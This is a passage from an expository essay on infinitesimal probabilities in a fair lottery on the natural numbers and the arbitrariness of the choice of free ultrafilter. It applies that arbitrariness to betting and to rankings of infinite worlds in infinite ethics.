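T shows why the extra requirement matters. The numbers from m! up to (m + 1)! have a total weight of about ln(m + 1), so T's successive blocks and gaps, starting with its first block, weigh about ln 3, ln 4, ln 5 and so on. Because neighbouring terms are nearly equal, T's share of the weight, counted from 1, converges to 1/2. But the blocks and gaps keep getting longer, even on a logarithmic scale, so for any D, some stretches from x to Dx lie entirely inside T and others lie entirely outside it. Averaging over stretches of one kind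 or the other gives weakly thinnable probabilities that assign T the value 1 or 0, and mixtures of these give every value in between, so T is just as indeterminate as before.

One could insist on starting from 1 and give T the probability 1/2, but the difficulty would then return for the set of numbers whose *number* of binary digits lies in K. The numbers of each digit length have a total weight of about ln 2, so this set's share of the weight swings between 1/3 and 2/3, just as the running share of K does.

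If K has probability 1/2 on this approach, every single ticket has probability zero. The set of powers of 2 also has probability zero, so calculating how likely the exponent is to lie in K, given that a power of 2 is drawn, would mean dividing by zero. Some sets have no probability. Kerkvliet and Meester see no reason in principle why every set should have one, since not every set of real numbers has a length. They also allow two sets to have probabilities when their intersection has none. On such a collection of sets, finite additivity alone does not protect a bettor from a guaranteed loss, so they prove separately that their probabilities do. They also show that a weakly thinnable probability can be extended to all sets, but their proof uses free ultrafilters, and the value of T is then arbitrary again.

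Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers say that Kerkvliet and Meester's results may be worth exploring within their own theory, but they do not pursue the idea. One simple way to combine infinitesimals with Kerkvliet and Meester's value of 1/2 for K is to mix the two theories. Let W be a weakly thinnable probability defined on all sets, let ε be a positive infinitesimal, and define Q(A) = (1 − ε)W(A) + εP_U(A). Each ticket then has the same positive probability, ε/α, finite additivity holds, and the probability of K is infinitely close to 1/2. But α terms of ε/α add up to ε, not to 1, so the mixture breaks the infinite sum rule that Wenmackers and Horsten introduced to preserve SUM. It also still leaves T undetermined.

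### Fixing the number system or the number of tickets

Some well-known objections to infinitesimal probabilities also concern arbitrariness and are easy to confuse with Kremer's. Elga considered laws of nature that "ascribe zero chance to any individual history" (quoted by Bottazzi and Katz), and objected that there are too many infinitesimal chances to choose from as replacements for zero.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss has a similar theorem. He states in *arbitrariness and infinitesimals* (2018) that any finitely additive probability with at least one non-real value has uncountably many rivals that agree with it wherever its value is real and put all events in the same order of probability. Keeping the standard part of every probability and doubling the infinitesimal remainder gives one such rival, in which each ticket has probability 2/α instead of 1/α.

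Doubling the infinitesimal remainder turns a value of 2/3 + 1/(3α) for K into 2/3 + 2/(3α) and leaves a value of 1/3 unchanged, so it can't turn either value into the other. It also can't change which of two sets is more probable, whereas choosing a different free ultrafilter can change whether K is more or less probable than the even numbers. A reply to Elga and Pruss therefore doesn't by itself answer Kremer.

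Bottazzi and Katz (2020) give such an answer in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, and the Applicability of Hyperreals*. They first argue that the number system itself need not be arbitrary. Kanovei and Shelah (2004) explicitly defined a particular system of hyperreal numbers (real numbers extended by infinitesimals and infinite numbers). Some systems are also unique, up to a renaming of their members, once we fix their size and a certain richness condition. Pruss accepts both points.

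Bottazzi and Katz reply to the theorem by distinguishing internal from external objects. Roughly, internal objects are those we can build position by position from sequences of ordinary ones. By the transfer principle, they obey the same elementary laws as ordinary objects. A lottery on the tickets 1 to H, where H is an infinite whole number, is internal and called hyperfinite. Since n equal probabilities that add up to 1 must each be 1/n, each of the H tickets must have probability 1/H. If we double this, the H probabilities add up to 2. Bottazzi and Katz show that Pruss's rival functions are all external, and they call them parasitic on the original function. The sequel, *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020), concludes that internal hyperfinite measures are not underdetermined.

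That seems right once H is given, but K's probability depends on H. Fix one number system and let N be any infinite whole number in it. A lottery with H = 4^N − 1 tickets gives K the probability 1/3, and one with H = 2·4^N − 1 tickets gives it 2/3 + 1/(3H). For T, H = (2N)! − 1 gives a probability infinitely close to 0, and H = (2N + 1)! − 1 gives one infinitely close to 1. All four lotteries are internal and fair, and all belong to the same system. The indeterminacy that Kremer found in the choice of U is now in the choice of H. (P_U itself amounts to the lottery with H = α.)

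A defender could reply that the probability of K in a finite lottery also depends on the number of tickets, n, and nobody concludes that finite lotteries are indeterminate. But a finite lottery has a definite number of tickets, while the tickets 1, 2, 3, ... do not determine a value of H. A hyperfinite lottery has tickets with infinite numbers as well as finite ones, and Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers object that theories of such lotteries do not address the lottery on the natural numbers at all.

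Bottazzi and Katz would not accept that the natural numbers have this special status, because in their view the same process can have several good mathematical models. In their 2025 history, they give the example of a fair spinner, a pointer equally likely to stop in any direction. No selection from the usual requirements on such a spinner determines a unique model, with or without infinitesimals. They do not think this is necessarily a drawback, since different models can capture different aspects of the process. This puts them close to Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers on uniqueness.

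### Requiring indifference to labels

The most radical reply is that K should never have had a probability. Peter van Inwagen suggested, in correspondence with Pruss and Alvin Plantinga, that in a fair infinite lottery every finite set of tickets has probability 0, every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability 1, and no other set has a probability. Pruss now finds the proposal appealing and proves that it follows from LABEL. This assignment is the only finitely additive, real-valued probability that no relabelling can change, apart from a trivial one defined only for the empty set and the set of all tickets.

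The proof resembles the thirds argument against LABEL. A set is "divided" if it and its complement are both infinite. Some relabelling turns any divided set into any other, so either all divided sets have the same probability or none has one. The even numbers split into two divided sets, so a shared probability would have to equal twice itself, which makes it 0. The even and odd numbers together would then have probability 0 instead of 1, so no divided set has a probability. Pruss adds that with infinitesimals, a set of n tickets can have probability nε and its complement 1 − nε, but divided sets still have no probability.

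K and T are divided, so their indeterminacy disappears, but the even numbers also lose their probability of 1/2. Norton's notion of chance is no better, since it makes K, T and the even numbers equally likely.

Wenmackers replies that Norton has answered a vaguer question, in which we know only that there are infinitely many tickets. Their labels are then arbitrary, and so is any probability based on them. But the natural numbers come in an order, which makes the stretches from 1 to n a natural place to start. Wenmackers also argues that not every relabelling should count, using the cosmologist Paul Steinhardt's example of a sack with infinitely many pennies and infinitely many quarters. We could match the coins one to one or put ten pennies with every quarter, and we would get different proportions. Both methods require us to see what a coin is before we decide where it goes. Wenmackers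 allows only labellings in which the choice of the nth coin does not depend on its type, such as those made by drawing coins blindly.

This is a reasonable defence of giving the even numbers probability 1/2, since their running share converges in the usual order. It doesn't help with K, whose running share keeps oscillating even in that order.

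## What the result means for bets and for comparing infinite worlds

Kremer set out only to show how large the indeterminacy is. Wenmackers, who cites the result in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, draws no consequences from it for betting or ethics. The arguments about K below are therefore derived from Kremer's theorem and are not his own views. Writers on infinite ethics have noticed that the choice of a free ultrafilter also matters in their field, but they use different examples.

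### A ticket on K

Suppose a ticket costs 1/2 and pays 1 if the winning number lies in K. Its expected gain is P_U(K) − 1/2. Since P_U(K) can be infinitely close to any value from 1/3 to 2/3, the expected gain runs from −1/6 to +1/6, depending on U. The buyer expects to lose a third of the price at one extreme and to gain a third at the other.

The same ticket on the odd numbers has an expected gain of either 0 or 1/(2α), so U can only break a tie. If the seller takes a billionth off the price, the expected gain is positive under every U. With K, the seller would have to cut the price from 1/2 to below 1/3 to get the same agreement.

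Suppose Ann's ultrafilter contains the set of positions 3, 15, 63, ..., so she gives K a probability of 1/3. Bob's contains the set 1, 7, 31, ..., so he gives K a probability infinitesimally above 2/3. If Ann sells Bob the ticket for 1/2, each expects to gain 1/6.

People who make bets like this usually have different information or weigh it differently. Ann and Bob, however, both accept that the lottery is fair, know exactly which numbers belong to K, and agree on K's running share at every position. They disagree only about which infinite sets of positions are large.

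Ann and Bob are both coherent in de Finetti's sense. Their probabilities are finitely additive, so no finite collection of bets at either person's prices guarantees that person a loss. A third party can still profit by buying the ticket from Ann for 0.35 and selling it to Bob for 0.65, which yields 0.30 whatever number wins. One person who used Bob's ultrafilter in the morning and Ann's in the afternoon could lose 0.30 in the same way, so anyone who chooses an ultrafilter for betting has to keep using it to avoid such losses.

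Suppose somebody could run the lottery a thousand times, with independent draws. Getting about 333 winners in K would support Ann, while getting about 667 would support Bob. They would therefore learn something about the lottery that its fairness doesn't determine.

### Picking one ultrafilter or keeping them all

A person who picks one U and acts on it gets a verdict on every bet. The main objection is that the verdict on K has no basis except that pick. Neither Ann, who would sell, nor Bob, who would buy, can give the other a reason to switch.

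This policy is also probably impossible to carry out. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses hyperreal numbers for infinite sums, points out that we can't quite choose a specific theory because no finite description picks out a free ultrafilter. Ann can settle the bet on K by deciding that U contains 3, 15, 63, ..., but this leaves open whether the set T is almost certain to contain the winner or almost certain not to. Her decision narrows the family of ultrafilters without picking out a single one.

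The other policy is to keep the whole family and use a rule for imprecise probabilities. The simplest such rule is to buy a ticket if buying has a positive expected gain under every U, and to sell it if selling does. For K, the rule is to buy below 1/3 and sell above 2/3, with no verdict in between. For T, there is no verdict at any price between 0 and 1.

This rule is not arbitrary, but it allows a person to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers Ann a ticket on K for 0.45 and later a ticket on the complement of K at the same price. The rule doesn't settle whether she should buy either ticket, so she may refuse both, even though together they cost 0.90 and are certain to pay 1. Someone with a single U would buy at least one, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and at least one must therefore exceed 0.45.

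A more cautious rule rates each option by its lowest expected gain under any U. That gain is about −0.12 for each ticket, so Ann refuses the first ticket and then, for the same reason, the second. This is no improvement on a rule that gives no verdict.

If Ann knows about both offers in advance, there is no difficulty, because buying the pair is profitable under every U. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she can treat her earlier refusal as a commitment to ultrafilters that give K at most 0.45, and buy the second ticket. This avoids the loss, but every such commitment shrinks the family and moves her closer to the first policy. For a single bet on K, keeping the family seems better, since there is no reason to prefer one U. Over a long series of bets, a person who doesn't want to forgo certain profits will act more and more like someone who picked one U.

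### Adding up welfare

An infinitesimal advantage matters to a bettor only if the stakes are infinite. In ethics they may be.

A utilitarian compares two worlds by adding up the welfare in each. If a world contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, helping one more person changes neither total in ordinary cardinal arithmetic, so every act seems equally good. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this problem infinitarian paralysis and considers using hyperreal numbers to solve it.

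Bostrom's first attempt takes the list of individual welfare levels as a hyperreal number. This fails because changing finitely many terms of the list leaves the number the same, so helping one person would still make no difference. The second attempt uses running totals. We number the people 1, 2, 3, ..., add up the welfare of the first n for each n, and treat the sequence of totals as one number. A world where everyone has welfare 1 then has the value α, and a world where everyone has 2 has the value 2α. If one person in the first world gains two units, its value rises to α + 2. (Bostrom and Ord write ω for α.)

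Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, likewise obtains a complete ranking of all infinite sequences of welfare levels. Pivato (2014), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, shows conversely that any ranking that meets a few conditions can be represented by nonstandard sums. One condition is separability, which means roughly that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on the ranking. Wenmackers recommends a theory of this kind for use with infinitesimal probabilities, which do not combine well with real-valued utilities.

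The formula is the same as the one for P_U, but without the final division by n. If the members of a set A have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0, the total welfare is α times P_U(A). Multiplying by α can turn an infinitesimal difference in probability into a finite difference in welfare, and it always turns a finite difference in probability into an infinite difference in welfare.

### Two worlds that the ultrafilter ranks

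In the K-world, person m has welfare 1 if m is in K and 0 otherwise. In the half-world, everyone has 1/2.

| People counted | Total in the K-world | Total in the half-world | Lead of the K-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| 63 | 21 | 31.5 | −10.5 |
| 127 | 85 | 63.5 | 21.5 |
| 255 | 85 | 127.5 | −42.5 |

After n people, the K-world leads the half-world by n/6 + 1/3 at the end of each block of K and trails it by n/6 at the end of each gap. The K-world is better by α/6 + 1/3 with Bob's ultrafilter and worse by α/6 with Ann's, and both differences are infinite. With some other ultrafilters the two worlds are exactly equal, because the lead changes by 1/2 with each person and so returns to zero infinitely often.

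Bostrom already had an example of a ranking that depends on U. He compares a world with welfare levels 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, ... with one where everybody has 0. The running totals of the first world are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, ..., so depending on U, it is better by one unit, worse by one unit or equally good. Ord uses the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., which equals α/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions is in U and −α/2 if the set of even positions is. This difference is infinite, but the example requires welfare levels that grow without bound.

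Requiring α to be divisible by every natural number settles both examples, since they depend only on the remainder when n is divided by 3 or by 2. Bostrom's two worlds are then equal, and Ord's sum is −α/2. The condition does not settle how the K-world compares with the half-world, even though the K-world needs only the welfare levels 0 and 1.

Bostrom mentions the defence that our intuitions are indeterminate too, which Kremer later suggested for the lottery. In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a 2026 response to Ord, Schmied finds the indeterminacy tolerable for similar reasons and considers some of the examples contrived. One could also call the K-world contrived.

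But the example need not be contrived. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each person to decide whether they get welfare 1 or 0. The set of people with welfare 1 almost certainly has a density, so U affects its probability only infinitesimally. But the coin-toss world's lead over the half-world is a random walk with steps of 1/2, which with probability 1 eventually rises above every bound and falls below every bound. Some ultrafilters contain a set of positions along which the lead grows without limit, and under these the coin-toss world is infinitely better. Under others, it is infinitely worse. So although sets like K may be rare among randomly chosen sets, almost every randomly chosen set gives a world whose ranking against the half-world depends on the ultrafilter.

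Ord suggests averaging over ultrafilters as a possibility for later work. If half of them contain the odd positions, the average value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... is 1/4, which several classical methods for divergent series also give. Schmied cites this idea as another reason to worry less about arbitrariness. For the K-world, the weights would have to be exactly right. If we treat α as the same number for Ann and Bob and give their ultrafilters equal weight, the average lead is 1/6. If we give Ann's ultrafilter a weight of 51 per cent, the K-world is infinitely worse again. Ord acknowledges that defining an appropriate average is hard.

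### When all free ultrafilters agree

For now, Ord keeps the whole family, as Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers do for probabilities. Applying this approach to welfare leads back to a test that doesn't require ultrafilters.

Let D(n) be the running total of world A minus that of world B after n people, and let S be the set of positions n at which D(n) is at least 0. A is at least as good as B under U if and only if S is in U, by the definition of order for hyperreal numbers.

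If D(n) is at least 0 from some position on, S leaves out only finitely many positions, so every free ultrafilter contains S. If D(n) is negative at infinitely many positions, some free ultrafilter contains the set of those positions and not S. Under that ultrafilter, A is worse than B.

All free ultrafilters therefore agree that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's running total is at least as high as B's from some point on. This is a form of the overtaking criterion, which economists use to compare infinite sequences of welfare. The earliest papers on the criterion that *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) cites are Atsumi (1965) and von Weizsäcker (1965).

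Ord states a strict form, in which A is better than B if A's running total stays above B's from some point on. If odd-numbered people have welfare 1 and the rest 0, the running total leads the half-world's by 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, .... Every free ultrafilter ranks this world at least as high as the half-world, but not every one ranks it higher.

Neither form ranks the K-world against the half-world. If we replace the half-world with a world where everyone has the same welfare c, the K-world is at least as good as that world for c up to 1/3 and worse for c above 2/3. These are the same thresholds as for the ticket.

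The family is far more useful for choices that affect only finitely many people. After the last person affected, D(n) stays constant at the net gain, so all free ultrafilters agree on the ranking and on the size of the difference. For example, giving seven more units to one person in the K-world improves it by seven units, whichever U we use. This agreement is enough to avoid paralysis in the cases that worried Bostrom most.

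The agreement breaks down once we consider risk. Suppose that an act reduces welfare by a thousand units and has a one-in-a-million chance of turning the half-world into the K-world. Its expected value is infinite and positive with Bob's ultrafilter, and infinite and negative with Ann's. The thousand units are too few to change either sign. Ord accepts that hyperreal sums are "fanatical", meaning that any ordinary positive chance of an infinite gain outweighs every finite consideration. If we use the whole family, this fanaticism leaves us with no verdict on the act, however small its chance of producing the K-world, as long as that chance is not infinitesimal.

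Picking one U would restore a complete ranking, but nobody can write U down. Ord, and Goodman and Lederman, cite work by Zame, Lauwers and others showing that the same objection applies to every complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Strong Pareto requires a world to be better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Finite Anonymity requires that rearranging welfare levels among finitely many people makes no difference to the ranking. Any ranking that meets both conditions either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or depends on something like the axiom of choice, in which case nobody can describe it explicitly.

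### People have no natural order

The running totals depend on the order in which people are counted. Numbers have a natural order, which Wenmackers could use to defend the probability of 1/2 for the even numbers. Bostrom reports a suggestion by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan that regions of space and time may have such an order too, but people do not.

Relisting the same people, without changing anyone's welfare, can do everything that changing the ultrafilter did. If we alternate between people in K and people outside it, the K-world becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and is either better than the half-world by 1/2 or equal to it, depending on U. If we list two people from K for each person outside it, the K-world is better by about α/6 under every U, and if we reverse that ratio, it is worse by about α/6.

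Ord sees no way to apply the method to a mere set of persons. Ord instead adds up welfare across space, inside a growing sphere or cube, but concedes that physical space seems to have no privileged starting point. A reader's comment on Schmied shows how much the starting point can matter. The sequences 1, −1, 2, −2, ... and −1, 1, −2, 2, ... are equally good if the even positions are in U. If we put one person with welfare 0 at the front of both, the first sequence becomes better by α. The comparison between the K-world and the half-world is less sensitive to the starting point, since an extra person at the front changes the lead by only 1/2.

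Goodman and Lederman start from a population without any order. Their condition of Permutation Invariance requires a ranking of two worlds to stay the same when we relabel the people in both worlds in the same way. This excludes the overtaking criterion. It also excludes every complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, by an argument they credit to Amanda Askell. The argument uses two infinite groups with no members in common. In the first world, the first group has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. In the second world, the second group has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Swapping the groups exchanges the two worlds, so neither can be better than the other, and a complete ranking must make them equally good. If we lower one member of the first group from 1 to 0 in the first world, infinitely many members of that group still have welfare 1. The same argument then makes the altered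 world equal to the second world, and therefore to the first. But Strong Pareto makes the altered world worse than the first.

Goodman and Lederman then ask how much of a ranking is still possible. For worlds with finitely many welfare levels, they add a condition about mixtures of worlds and identify the most extensive ranking that meets all their conditions. It ranks A at least as high as B if some finite group of people has at least as high a total in A as in B, and so does every finite group that includes it. The K-world and the half-world are then incomparable, because we can always add enough people from K to put the K-world ahead, or enough from outside K to put it behind. For the same reason, the K-world is no longer comparable even with a world where everyone has 1/4, although every free ultrafilter ranks the K-world higher when the people come in the order 1, 2, 3, ....
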